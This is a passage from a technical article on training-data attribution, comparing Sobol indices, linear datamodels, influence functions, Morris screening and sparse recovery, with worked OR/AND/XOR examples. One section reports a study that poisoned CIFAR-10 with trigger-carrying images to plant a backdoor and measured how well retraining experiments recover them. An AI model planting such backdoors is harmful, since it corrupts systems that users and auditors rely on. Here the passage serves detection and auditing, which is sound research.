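where βᵢ is the average of f with group i in, minus the average with it out. (This is the mean removal effect with its sign flipped.) So f₀ plus the sum of these lines is itself an additive predictor. Its errors consist entirely of interaction terms, which are uncorrelated with every zᵢ, and no other choice of coefficients can reduce them. The best additive predictor therefore explains a share of the variance equal to the sum of the first-order indices, S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₖ.

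If that sum is 0.6, no method that gives each group one number can explain more than 60% of the variance, or reach a correlation above √0.6 ≈ 0.77 with the true results. Better Hessians and more retraining runs can bring a method closer to this limit but not past it. The linear datamodeling score is a partial exception because it uses ranks. If f were the exponential of a sum, additive scores could put every subset in the right order and still miss some of the variance.

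### Two groups that can substitute, combine or cancel

Suppose the behavior measure is 1 if a model gives a certain answer and 0 if it doesn't, and only two groups of documents matter. In the OR case, training on either group is enough to produce the answer, so the groups are redundant. In the AND case, the model must be trained on both, so they are complementary. In the XOR case, the model gives the answer only when trained on exactly one group. This could happen if the two groups contradict each other and the measure is instead whether the model answers confidently. A model trained on neither group would lack the information to answer, and one trained on both would hedge.

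| Groups in the training set | OR | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At p = 0.5 the four rows are equally likely. For OR, the average of f is 3/4 and the variance is 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16. f is always 1 with A in and averages 1/2 with A out, so β_A = 1/2 and V_A = 1/4 × (1/2)² = 1/16. V_B is the same, which leaves 1/16 for the interaction. Each group therefore has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3. AND has the same indices.

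| At p = 0.5 | OR | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index of each group | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Total index of each group | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Effect of removing A from the full data | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Effect of removing both | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Sobol indices detect effects that single removals miss. In the OR case, removing either group alone has no effect, but each group has a total index of 2/3, so both matter.

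But a Sobol index doesn't measure the size of a removal effect. OR and AND have identical indices, although removing A does nothing under OR and eliminates the behavior under AND. This is because swapping "in" with "out" and 0 with 1 turns OR into AND, and neither swap changes a variance when the coin is fair. So the indices show that the groups interact, but not whether they are redundant or complementary. They also don't distinguish data that makes a harmful answer more likely from data that makes it less likely, because squaring removes the sign.

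XOR is the extreme case for linear methods. Removing A changes f by +1 when B is present and by −1 when B is absent, so the average effect is zero. Both first-order indices are zero, and the best additive predictor is a constant, even though A and B together completely determine f.

Anyone who has the runs can recover the missing sign. The quantity

f(both) − f(A only) − f(B only) + f(neither)

is −1 for OR, +1 for AND and −2 for XOR. The interaction variance is its square times p²(1 − p)². Reporting the signed number next to the indices costs nothing extra and separates the first two cases, provided both groups push the behavior measure upward.

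### The answer depends on how the experimenter samples

Now suppose each group is included with probability 0.9, which is closer to the full dataset.

| At p = 0.9 | OR | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index of each group | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Total index of each group | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Share of variance from the interaction | 82% | 5% | 22% |

OR and AND have different Sobol indices even though their interaction variances are both 0.0081, because the total variance is 0.0099 for OR and 0.154 for AND. Interaction therefore accounts for about 82% of the variance with OR and 5% with AND. With OR, the answer disappears only when both groups are removed, which happens in 1% of draws. With AND, it disappears when either group is removed, which happens in 19% of draws. In nearly all of those draws only one group is missing, so the result is close to a sum of separate effects.

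Changing p can also change which group looks most important. Suppose the OR example had a third group, C, that raises the behavior measure by 0.4 regardless of A and B. At p = 0.5, A would have higher first-order and total indices than C. At p = 0.9, both indices would be higher for C. Hart and Gremaud cite earlier work in which changing the input distribution reordered the indices of an engineering model.

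In engineering, the distribution usually represents real uncertainty, such as how much water a river will carry next year. We already know which documents were in the training set, so p is a design choice, and it should match the removals we want to study. A value near 1 suits questions about deleting a little of the data. Questions about large joint removals need a lower p, which means studying models trained on much less data than the real one.

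The choice of groups matters as much. Suppose a measure of some behavior rises by 1 if any of ten copies of a document is present, and by another 1 if an unrelated group is present. If separate fair coin flips decide whether to include each copy and the unrelated group, all ten copies are almost never left out at once. Each copy then has a total index of about 0.2%, and the ten together have one of only 0.4%. If the experimenter instead uses one coin flip for all ten copies, their index as a group is 50%. A low total index is good evidence about removals that the sampling often produces, but weak evidence about rarer ones.

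Redundant data do not necessarily make the inputs dependent. Two groups can have nearly identical contents while independent coin flips decide whether each is included, and then the decomposition holds exactly. The sampling design can make the inputs dependent. Many attribution experiments, including the linear datamodeling score, draw subsets of a fixed size, so including one group makes the others slightly less likely to be included. This hardly matters among thousands of examples. But with only two groups and subsets of exactly one group, the OR function always equals 1, so the experiment cannot detect the redundancy. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) explains that when inputs are dependent, the decomposition is no longer unique and the indices are no longer shares of variance.

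### What a datamodel coefficient contains

The coefficient βᵢ of a linear datamodel also depends on p. It is 1 − p for each group in the OR example, p in the AND example and 1 − 2p in the XOR example. As p approaches 1, these coefficients approach 0, 1 and −1, which are the effects of removing one group from the full data, with the signs flipped. At lower p, the coefficient also averages over settings in which other groups are missing.

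Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, work out the relation to influence functions. They study groups that are whole training tasks, and they assume that f extends smoothly to fractional weights. Let gᵢ be the influence function of group i, and let hᵢⱼ be the second derivatives of f at full weights. For independent flips, the fitted coefficient is the covariance of zᵢ with f, divided by the variance of zᵢ. Substituting the second-order Taylor expansion of f gives their Proposition 3.1:

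βᵢ ≈ gᵢ − (1 − p) × (sum of hᵢⱼ over all j) + ½(1 − 2p) hᵢᵢ.

The sum includes j = i, and collecting the hᵢᵢ terms makes the formula easier to interpret:

βᵢ ≈ (gᵢ − ½hᵢᵢ) − (1 − p) × (sum of hᵢⱼ over the other groups j).

The first bracket estimates, to second order, how much f falls when only group i is removed from the full dataset. The rest adds up the group's interactions with every other group, weighted by 1 − p, the fraction of the other groups missing from an average training set. For OR, written as z_A + z_B − z_A z_B, the influence function is 0 and the interaction is −1, so the formula gives 1 − p, which is the exact value.

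The approximation requires small third derivatives and many more retraining runs than groups. The average of 100 numbers is an example where the third derivatives are not small. At p = 0.5, the formula gives datamodel coefficients 1.5 times as large as the influence functions, but they are actually about twice as large. Influence functions are accurate for removing one number but not for removing 50. A datamodel is also a linear approximation, but it is centered on a different amount of data, so its coefficients are nearly right for removing 50 numbers and about twice too large for removing one.

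When the interactions are close to zero, the two kinds of score agree. Zhang and colleagues checked this on a small binary classification problem where f was nearly linear. The datamodel coefficients and influence functions correlated at 0.96 with each other, and at 0.98 and 0.97, respectively, with the measured effects of removing single examples. But on a harder problem, modular arithmetic, the curvature of the training loss kept rising under ordinary gradient descent, and the linear datamodel's score on held-out subsets eventually dropped to 0.01. Two optimizers that discourage sharp curvature kept the score roughly steady. Zhang and colleagues also fit a kernel surrogate, a datamodel that can represent interactions.

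### Why datamodels often look linear

In 2022, Ilyas and colleagues found that linear datamodels worked surprisingly well on fresh random subsets. They also used the CIFAR-10 coefficients to predict the effects of much smaller, deliberately chosen removals from the full training set, ranging from 10 to 1,280 images. The removed images included those most similar to the test image by several measures and those with the most extreme coefficients. Predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.96. On a dataset of satellite images, the correlation was 0.90, using datamodels fitted on random subsets containing 75% of the training data.

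These correlations pool many test images and removal sizes, so they partly reflect differences in effect size. They are still strong evidence that additive prediction can work for image classifiers. Datamodels fitted at other subset sizes also correlated strongly with the outcomes, but each predicted the effects of some kinds of removal better than others, as one would expect if the coefficients depend on p.

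In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation based on harmonic analysis, which writes f as a sum of products of the centered, rescaled inputs, with one product for each set of training examples. For coin-flip inputs, this is the decomposition behind Sobol indices, with signed coefficients whose squares are the variances. The cap described above is their result that the best linear datamodel's squared error equals the sum of the squared coefficients for all sets of two or more examples.

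Their argument that this error should often be small uses noise stability. Take a random training set z and make a second one, z′, by keeping each coin flip with probability ρ and redrawing it otherwise. The average product of the two results is

average of f(z)f(z′) = f₀² + ρB₁ + ρ²B₂ + ρ³B₃ + …,

where B₁ is the total first-order variance, B₂ the total variance of two-way interactions, and so on. Small values of ρ shrink the interaction terms fastest. If two training sets that share few redrawn-in-common examples nevertheless give similar results, then f₀² and B₁ must make up most of the total, which leaves little for interactions. Saunshi and colleagues expect this of test behavior on large datasets, where two random samples from the same source usually teach similar things.

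The formula also lets an experimenter estimate B₁ without fitting a datamodel. The experimenter measures the average product at a few values of ρ, fits a polynomial and reads off B₁. The number of runs needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of training examples. This takes little compute, and it lets the experimenter find out how well any additive method could do before choosing one.

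Saunshi and colleagues used this method on 1,000 test examples and found that interaction terms made up less than 10% of the total for almost half of them. This supports linearity less than it seems to, because their total is the average of f², which includes the squared mean f₀². In the OR example at p = 0.9, interactions are 0.8% of the average of f² but 82% of the variance, so the linear fit looks nearly perfect by the first measure even though it misses most of the variation caused by changing the data. They also report that the fit is much worse for examples near the decision boundary. Their choice of denominator could produce part of that pattern, since the average margin there is close to zero and f₀² adds almost nothing to the total.

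They also constructed a case where linearity fails badly. A model classifies a test image correctly only if more than half of a set of closely related training examples are present. Suppose there are 20 such examples and p = 0.9. One example changes the result only when exactly 10 of the other 19 are included. The probability of this is about 0.00003, which is the example's datamodel coefficient. The datamodel therefore predicts that removing 10 of the 20 from the full data will lower f by about 0.0003. The actual drop is from 1 to 0, so the prediction is about 3,000 times too small. With 40 related examples and 20 removed, it is about 60 million times too small.

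For the same function with 20 examples, each coefficient is 0.18 at p = 0.5, so the predicted fall from removing 10 is 1.8, which is too large. Additive predictors explain 64% of the variance at p = 0.5 and 0.03% at p = 0.9. If f is instead a smooth S-shaped function of the number of related examples, its log-odds are exactly additive. Saunshi and colleagues suggest this is why the margin, a closely related quantity, worked so well as the output for datamodels.

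### Shapley effects

The total indices of all the groups can add up to more than 1, because each interaction counts once for every group in it. In the OR example they add up to 4/3. Owen proposed a measure in 2014, now called the Shapley effect, that avoids this by dividing the variance of each interaction equally among its members. Each group gets half of a two-way interaction, a third of a three-way interaction, and so on. The Shapley effects add up to 1, and each lies between the group's first-order and total indices. *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* (2020) gives a tighter upper limit for independent inputs, which is the mean of the two indices.

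Shapley effects are named after the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's earnings among its members according to what each possible subset of the team would have earned. For Shapley effects, the "earnings" of a set of inputs are the share of variance it explains. Data attribution more commonly uses the Shapley value to divide the behavior measure itself among the training examples, so an example's share can be positive or negative.

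Shapley effects are convenient for dividing importance among groups but less useful for finding interactions. Each group's Shapley effect is 1/2 in the OR, AND and XOR examples, and it would also be 1/2 for two equal groups that didn't interact. Rabitti and Borgonovo make this point about Shapley effects in general in *A Shapley--Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*, and extend the measure to provide information about interactions. For judging whether linear scores can be trusted, the gap between the first-order and total indices is more informative than any value between the two, such as a Shapley effect.

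Shapley effects remain well defined when inputs are dependent. But *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* notes that they then can't separate interaction from dependence, and can be positive for an input that has no effect. Experimenters who randomize the inputs themselves can avoid this problem by drawing them independently.

### The cost in retraining runs

The standard method estimates the indices without computing every term of the decomposition. As Hart and Gremaud describe it, the method starts with two independent tables of coin flips, A and B, each with N rows and one column for each of the k groups. For each group i, it then makes another table by copying A and replacing column i with column i of B. Each row of each table specifies a training set, so the total number of runs is N(k + 2).

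Matching rows of A and the third table differ at most in group i. Half the average squared difference between their values of f estimates the numerator of the total index. Matching rows of B and the third table share only group i, so the covariance between their values of f estimates the numerator of the first-order index.

With 20 groups and N = 1,000, this takes 22,000 runs. At 17 seconds per run, the speed that Ilyas and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10, the runs would take about four days on one graphics processor. At an hour per run, they would take two and a half years. Treating each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images as its own group would take 50 million runs, or about 27 years at 17 seconds each. Sobol indices are therefore practical for a modest number of groups, such as data sources or topics, but not for individual examples.

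Researchers use large samples even when each evaluation is fast. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, used a sample size of 65,536 to analyze a tiny network that predicts diabetes from eight patient measurements. They varied the inputs of a trained network, which takes a fraction of a second per evaluation, whereas varying the training data requires retraining each time. In the OR example at p = 0.5, N = 1,000 gives a standard error of about 0.04 on the total index of 0.67, and N = 100 gives about 0.12. Estimation is less efficient when p is high. At p = 0.9, redrawing a coin gives the same result 82% of the time, so the two training sets in most pairs of rows are identical.

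When there are only a few groups, training on every combination is better. Ten groups require 1,024 runs, compared with 12,000 for the standard method at N = 1,000, and full enumeration needs fewer runs for up to 13 groups. It also gives every interaction with its sign, and the experimenter can reweight the same results to get the indices for any p.

Run-to-run noise biases estimates of Sobol indices. If every run has its own random seed, the squared difference between two runs includes noise even when the group has no effect. Let λ be the noise variance divided by the variance from the choice of data, as before. Without correction, a total index of T is estimated as (T + λ)/(1 + λ). At the median λ of 3.43 that Vary and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, an irrelevant group would appear to have a total index of 0.77. At their value for GPT-2, 0.39, it would be 0.28. The experimenter can estimate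 the noise variance from repeated runs on the same data and subtract it from both the numerator and the denominator. Noise biases first-order indices downward because it inflates only their denominator, so uncorrected results exaggerate interaction.

Derivatives can reduce the computation needed if the experimenter takes them at many points. Duan and Ökten (2023), in *Derivative-Based Shapley Value for Global Sensitivity Analysis and Machine Learning Explainability*, review a bound for inputs that vary uniformly between 0 and 1. An input's total index is at most the average squared derivative with respect to that input, divided by π² times the variance of f. Applied to training data, the inputs would be fractional weights. If f is w_A + w_B − w_A w_B, a smooth version of OR, the derivative with respect to w_A is 1 − w_B. This derivative is zero at full weights, where an influence function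 would measure it, but its average square over all weights is 1/3. The bound on the total index of w_A is 0.69, and the true value is 0.57.

One trained model can supply the derivatives for all k groups at once, so N runs might replace N(k + 2). Morris screening is similar but uses finite changes instead of derivatives. The derivative bound is only an upper limit on the total index, so a large value doesn't prove that a group matters. Applying the bound to neural networks also requires influence functions that are accurate at every sampled weighting.

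## Can Morris screening detect interactions with few retraining runs?

Morris screening can often show which of 20 groups of training data matter, and which of those interact with something else, in about 210 retraining runs. Estimating Sobol indices for the same 20 groups takes about 22,000. The statistician Max Morris proposed the method for simulations with many inputs in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* (1991). *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) presents it as a method for studies that can't do enough runs to build an emulator (a fast statistical stand-in for the simulator), and gives an example with 44 runs.

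Nobody appears to have published a Morris study of training data. *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods* (Sadeghi and Matwin, 2024) screened the 784 pixels of handwritten digits but kept the classifier fixed. The design below, which retrains a model on different groups of data, is therefore a proposal. Its algebra holds for any behavior measure, but there is no evidence yet on how well it works for real models.

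### Trajectories and elementary effects

In Morris's method, each input takes one of a few evenly spaced levels. The experimenter runs the simulator at a random starting point, then changes the inputs one at a time in random order, each by a fixed step Δ, and reruns the simulator after each change. Each input keeps its new value while the remaining ones change. This path, called a trajectory, takes k + 1 runs for k inputs and gives one elementary effect per input. An elementary effect is the change in output when an input changes, divided by Δ.

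Repeating this from r random starting points takes r(k + 1) runs. Morris used three or four trajectories, according to *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015), and later authors suggest 10 to 50. With 20 inputs, ten trajectories take 210 runs, or about nine days at an hour per run.

Each input now has r elementary effects, d₁ to dᵣ, measured with the other inputs at different settings. Their summaries are

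μ = mean of dⱼ, μ* = mean of |dⱼ|, σ = standard deviation of dⱼ.

Morris used μ and σ. *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models* (Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli, 2007) added μ* because positive and negative effects can cancel in μ, making an important input look unimportant. An input with μ* near zero is negligible. If μ* is large and σ is near zero, the input has about the same effect everywhere. A large σ means the effect depends on the starting point, either because the response to that input is curved or because the input interacts with others. For ordinary inputs, these summaries can't distinguish curvature from interaction.

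### Switching groups of training data in and out

To apply the method to training data, we split the data into k groups and include each one in the starting set with probability 1/2. We train a model on that set and record the behavior measure. Then we go through the groups in random order, adding each group that is absent and removing each one that is present, and retrain from scratch after every change. A group's elementary effect is the behavior measure with the group minus the measure without it, given the other groups present at that step. This is the group's removal effect on that set with the sign flipped.

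A group of training data that is either included or left out has only one possible step, so its response can't be curved. If its elementary effects differ between trajectories, the cause must be interactions or run-to-run noise.

Because the starting set is uniformly random, the other groups form a uniformly random set at every later step too. The average elementary effect therefore estimates

(1/2ᵏ⁻¹) × sum of [f(S with the group) − f(S)] over all sets S of other groups.

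This is the Banzhaf value, a measure from game theory that *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) proposed for valuing training data. It also equals the group's coefficient in a linear datamodel at p = 0.5.

The elementary effects also determine the Sobol indices. At p = 0.5, with μ and σ taken over all backgrounds, the first-order index is proportional to μ² and the total index to μ² + σ². Morris screening and Sobol indices therefore measure the same thing when data is either included or left out, and most of the saving comes from using ten samples instead of 1,000. Some also comes from greater efficiency, because a Morris step always switches a group in or out, while the standard Sobol method randomly chooses again whether to include it, so at p = 0.5 half of its comparisons are between identical training sets. *Screening important inputs in models with strong interaction properties* (Saltelli,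 Campolongo and Cariboni, 2009) likewise describes a screening design whose runs also give accurate Sobol indices if there are enough of them.

### Two redundant groups and one additive group

Suppose the behavior measure is 1 if group A or group B is in the training set, plus 0.5 if group C is. A and B are redundant, and C has the same effect whatever else is present. One trajectory might start with B alone:

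| Step | Training set | Behavior measure | Elementary effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | B | 1 | |
| Add A | A, B | 1 | A: 0 |
| Add C | A, B, C | 1.5 | C: 0.5 |
| Remove B | A, C | 1.5 | B: 0 |

A and B both seem irrelevant here, because each one switched while the other was present. Another trajectory might start with C alone and add B first, which gives B an elementary effect of 1. Over many trajectories, A and B each have an effect of 1 half the time and 0 the other half:

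| Group | Fall when it alone leaves the full data | Mean elementary effect | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Leave-one-out retraining from the full data gives A and B, the redundant pair, scores of zero. Screening shows that all three groups matter equally on average, and that the effects of A and B depend on which other groups are present. The chance that A's effect is 0 in every trajectory is 6% with four trajectories and 0.1% with ten.

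The mean is still an additive score, so it predicts a fall of 0.5 when A is removed from the full data, but the actual fall is zero. The standard deviation indicates that the mean will sometimes be wrong by about that much.

As with Sobol indices, the numbers would be the same if the model needed both A and B. To tell redundant data from complementary data, we have to check which backgrounds produce the large effects. A redundant group has large effects when its substitute is absent, while a complementary group has them when its partner is present.

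### Results on simulators with 20 inputs

The evidence that small screening experiments work comes from deterministic simulators and test functions. Campolongo and colleagues tried the method on a 20-input function devised by Morris, which has strong interactions of up to four inputs. Their values of μ* from 210 runs were roughly proportional to total Sobol indices computed from 21,504 runs. They then screened 56 inputs of an atmospheric chemistry model in 570 runs. In a separate Sobol analysis, the 14 lowest-ranked inputs together accounted for less than 1% of the variance in each of the five outputs. This is good evidence that screening can identify inputs with little effect, at least over the sampled range.

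*Design of Experiments for Screening* reports tests with fewer runs on two functions of 20 inputs. On Morris's function, elementary effects identified 8 of the 10 important inputs with 42 runs and all 10 with 84. On the other function, where most of the important inputs had weaker effects, they identified 3 of 6 with 42 runs and 5 of 6 with 84 or 210. They never flagged an unimportant input as important. But the tests did not check whether the method diagnosed interactions correctly, and the researchers judged importance by looking at plots of μ* against σ. *An Efficient Morris Method-Based Framework for Simulation Factor Screening* replaces that visual judgment with a procedure that controls the share of false discoveries, although it also assumes a deterministic simulator.

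### Noise looks like interaction

Retraining isn't deterministic, and an elementary effect is the difference between two runs, so its noise variance is twice that of a single run. We can estimate how much this matters by adding 17 irrelevant groups to the three-group example, for a total of 20, and using the noise levels that Vary and colleagues measured on GPT-2 and CIFAR-10.

| | σ for A and B | σ for C and the irrelevant groups |
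|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.50 | 0 |
| GPT-2 noise | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| GPT-2 noise, five models per step | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 noise | 1.40 | 1.31 |

Ten trajectories give a standard deviation to within about 24%, so with one model per step the GPT-2 values would often overlap, and the CIFAR-10 values would be indistinguishable. Averaging five models per step would make the GPT-2 difference fairly clear, but would take 1,050 runs. The noise also inflates μ*, because μ* averages absolute values, which can't cancel. With GPT-2 noise and one model per step, a group with no effect would have a μ* of about 0.35. The signed mean does not have this bias, so researchers should report both when an experiment is noisy.

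The mean is the most robust part of the method. Wang and Jia estimated the values of 20 CIFAR-10 images, five of them mislabeled, in repeated runs that differed only in their random seeds. The average correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out rankings and 0.856 for Banzhaf rankings. A leave-one-out score depends on only two training sets, so noise from training on either one affects it fully, whereas the Banzhaf value spreads its weight evenly over all subsets. They also prove that the Banzhaf value tolerates the largest worst-case error before the order of two clearly different examples can flip, among a broad family of values that includes leave-one-out and the Shapley value.

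### What ten trajectories can miss

Screening requires the experimenter to choose the groups first, and it can't detect interactions inside a group because the group's members always change together. If A and B were one group, its elementary effect would be 1 every time, with a standard deviation (σ) of 0. A low σ therefore means only that the group doesn't interact with other groups. Merging groups can also help identify which ones interact. If two groups each have a large σ and the merged group doesn't, they were probably interacting with each other.

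The summaries also don't show which groups are a group's partners. The run records contain some of this information. In the example, A's effect is 1 exactly when B is out. But with 20 groups and only four trajectories, there is a 91% chance that at least one of the 18 unrelated groups matches A's pattern perfectly by coincidence, either directly or in reverse. Ten trajectories reduce that chance to about 3.5%, if there is no noise and A has only one partner.

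Rare combinations are a more serious problem for a safety audit. With five redundant groups, each one matters only when the other four are missing, which happens in 1 of 16 random backgrounds. There is therefore a 52% chance that all ten trajectories show zero effect for a given group. With ten redundant groups, the chance is 98%. Campolongo and colleagues improve coverage by generating 500 to 1,000 candidate trajectories and running the ten that are farthest apart, but even well-spaced trajectories include few backgrounds with nine particular groups missing.

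In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found a real case of this kind. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with 50 images that carried a trigger, a small pattern that made the classifier choose the attacker's label. Removing up to half of the training data at random had no effect on a poisoned prediction. The prediction changed only when somewhere between 10% and 50% of the data remained. So Lin and colleagues draw a new inclusion probability for each training set, so that both small and large sets occur. If that probability is uniform between 0 and 1, a group's average effect is its Shapley value instead of its Banzhaf value.

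Lowering the inclusion probability would also help Morris screening. At 0.1, each of the ten redundant groups would matter in 39% of backgrounds. A trajectory that starts with 10% of the groups ends with 90% of them, so the experimenter should return to the starting set after each switch, which still takes k + 1 runs. However, these models would train on much less data than the model under audit.

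### Testing many groups at once

When inputs outnumber the available runs, *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) recommends changing many inputs together. Sequential bifurcation, for example, compares a run that leaves out every input with a run that includes them all, then repeatedly splits the inputs in half and keeps only the halves that matter. It can find one important input among 1,024 in 12 runs. But it assumes that effects add up and all have the same sign, and it fails when inputs are redundant. If A and B land in different halves, training on A's half alone already produces the behavior. Adding B's half changes nothing, so the method discards B as harmless. *Design of Experiments for Screening* describes a variant that also runs the mirror image of each set. Here the mirror image is B's half alone, which also produces the behavior and so exposes the problem.

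A systematic fractional replicate design takes 2k + 2 runs for k groups, adding each group alone to an empty set and removing each alone from the full set. For 20 groups that is 42 runs, the same as two Morris trajectories. In an audit of fine-tuning data, the empty set corresponds to the model before fine-tuning. The design detects the redundant pair because A has an effect of 1 when added alone and 0 when removed from the full set. On both 20-input test functions, it found every important input without false alarms, but only with the more lenient of two thresholds. It can still miss interactions that appear only in sets between the empty and full ones. If a behavior needs at least two of four groups, adding one group to the empty set or removing one from the full set has no effect. A Morris trajectory tests each group against a random background, and the group changes the behavior in 3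 of the 8 possible combinations of the other three.

If only the average effects matter, independent random subsets give more precise estimates than trajectories for the same number of runs. Wang and Jia's estimator subtracts the average result of the runs without a group from the average of the runs with it, so every run contributes to every group's estimate. In the noise-free 20-group example, the standard error of A's mean effect is 0.16 with ten trajectories (210 runs) and 0.06 with 210 random subsets. Trajectories are worth using only because they also provide the spread.

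### Sparse recovery

With random subsets, one can even estimate more effects than there are runs, provided that most effects are zero, using a method called sparse recovery. Lin and colleagues use the LASSO, a linear regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to exactly zero. If s of n examples have nonzero effects, the number of retraining runs needs to grow only as s log n, but the constant factor is large. For the 50 poisoned images among 50,000, they trained about 12,500 models and found 54% of the poisoned images, and 97% of the images they flagged were poisoned. Fine-tuning the original model on about 18,700 subsets, instead of training from scratch, raised the share found to 87%.

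*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) applies sparse recovery to language model pretraining, with up to 1,000 subsets of about 11.4 million examples. It avoids retraining by learning a small adjustment to the frozen model's internal activations for each subset, meant to imitate the effect of training on that subset. STRIDE had the highest LDS of the methods compared on models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, but its scores were only 0.16 to 0.18. It also can't detect interactions, because it assumes that the effects of examples add up, and its training objective penalizes adjustments whose effects don't. Lin and colleagues' regression has a milder version of this limitation. It finds redundant data if their average effects are large enough, but doesn't show that they are redundant.

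Sparse recovery can include interactions if the regression has terms for them. With 20 groups there are 190 pairs, so a regression with a constant and all single and pairwise terms has 211 coefficients, one more than the number of runs in ten trajectories. *SPEX* (2025) searches for a small number of important interactions of any order, using thousands of samples. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needed about a tenth as many. It fits gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, and extracts the interactions from them. Most of the paper's experiments hide parts of a model's input, which requires no retraining, but it also applies the method to CIFAR-10 training images and finds both redundant and complementary sets. Its largest budget, 8n log₂ n samples for n inputs, would be about 690 runs for 20 groups.

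The saving depends on a pattern that Butler and colleagues observed in language and image-captioning models, where important interactions usually come with important effects of their smaller subsets. Nobody has established that training data behave this way. An XOR pair, where the behavior appears only if exactly one of two groups is present, violates the pattern completely because neither group has an average effect at p = 0.5. Trees that split on one input at a time therefore have no basis for splitting on either group first. Morris screening gives both groups a mean effect of 0 but a mean absolute effect of 1, so they stand out unless noise hides them. If screening narrows 20 groups to four, training on all 16 combinations of those four, with the other groups left in, would show which interact and in what direction.

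## How do engineers check a linear approximation of a noisy simulator?

An engineer studying a bridge or a reactor often has a simulator that takes hours per run and a linear approximation that takes seconds. Researchers in uncertainty quantification have developed checks for whether such an approximation is good enough. Retraining a model is like running a slow simulator whose inputs are the training data, so most of these checks also apply to attribution.

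### Changing one factor at a time

The simplest way to study a simulator is to set every input to its usual value and then change one at a time. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric argument against this practice, and *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) restates it. If three inputs each range over an interval of length 1, their possible combinations fill a cube. Starting at the center and moving one input by up to ½ always stays inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. That ball fills about half of the cube with three inputs, but only 0.25% with ten. Within the ball, the design explores only the lines through the center parallel to the axes.

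Changing one input at a time from a single starting point can never reveal an interaction, because that takes runs that change several inputs together. The small volume covered by one-at-a-time runs is not itself an error. If the response is linear, one run at the center and one per input determine it everywhere, and even a few hundred random runs wouldn't fill a ten-dimensional cube.

Leave-one-out retraining is a one-at-a-time design. It tests only the full training set and the sets that are missing one group of data. With 10 groups, that covers 11 of 1,024 possible training sets, and with 20 groups, 0.002% of them. Influence functions cover even less, because they are derivatives taken at the full training set. Saltelli and colleagues classify derivatives as one-at-a-time even when a single calculation yields all of them, as it does for influence functions. They classify the elementary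 effects method as global because it repeats the single changes from many starting points.

The full dataset is the right starting point for measuring the effect of removing one group from it. For joint removals, an extra check that takes little compute is to retrain without all the suspect groups at once and compare the resulting change with the sum of their individual effects. A clear mismatch shows that the groups interact, but a match is weaker evidence that they don't, because redundant and complementary groups can offset each other.

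One-at-a-time designs remain common. Saltelli and colleagues took the 20 most-cited papers on sensitivity analysis published between 2012 and 2017 in each of 19 subject areas, and kept 280 after removing duplicates and irrelevant papers. Of these, 41% used global methods, 34% changed one factor at a time, and 25% had no sensitivity analysis or an unclear method. At least 61% used nonlinear models. Engineering did better than most fields, with 38 global analyses and 16 one-at-a-time analyses, while medicine had 26 global and 30 one-at-a-time. The review's estimates of the failure rate range from just over 20% to 65%, partly because many papers don't reveal whether their model was linear, and a one-at-a-time design is adequate for a linear model.

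### The delta method and its Monte Carlo check

Engineers also use linear approximations to estimate how much an output will vary. Suppose the inputs x have mean μ and covariance matrix C, and the simulator computes g(x). Near the mean,

g(x) ≈ g(μ) + ∇g · (x − μ), and so Var(g) ≈ ∇gᵀ C ∇g.

Statisticians call this the delta method. *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (Sudret, 2012) describes the engineering version, the first-order second-moment method, which dates from 1969.

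Engineers usually check the approximation with Monte Carlo simulation. They draw random inputs, run the simulator on each, and compare the spread of the outputs with the spread the approximation predicts. If the output is roughly normal, about 50 runs are enough to estimate its standard deviation to within 10%. Rare events take far more runs because, as Sudret shows, the relative error of an estimated probability P after N runs is about 1/√(NP). Estimating a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 to within 10% therefore takes about 100,000 runs.

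For training data, the random inputs are the coin flips that include or exclude each group. If each group is included with probability p, the delta method predicts a variance of p(1 − p) times the sum of the squared influence scores. Suppose there are two redundant groups, either of which is enough to produce an answer, and p = 0.9. Both influence scores are zero at full weights, so the predicted variance is zero, but the actual variance is 0.0099. Linearizing at the average weights instead, as the delta method prescribes, raises each derivative to 0.1 and the predicted variance to 0.0018, which is still less than a fifth of the actual variance.

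The check also reveals errors that the linear datamodeling score (LDS) misses. Suppose the 100 numbers of the earlier example have a standard deviation of 20. The average of a random 50 of them has a standard deviation of 2, but the influence functions predict 1, even though their LDS is perfect. Anyone who has computed an LDS already has the retraining runs for this comparison and only needs to subtract the run-to-run noise from the measured variance. Still, the predictions for particular subsets can be wrong even when the spreads match.

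### Linearizing at the point of failure

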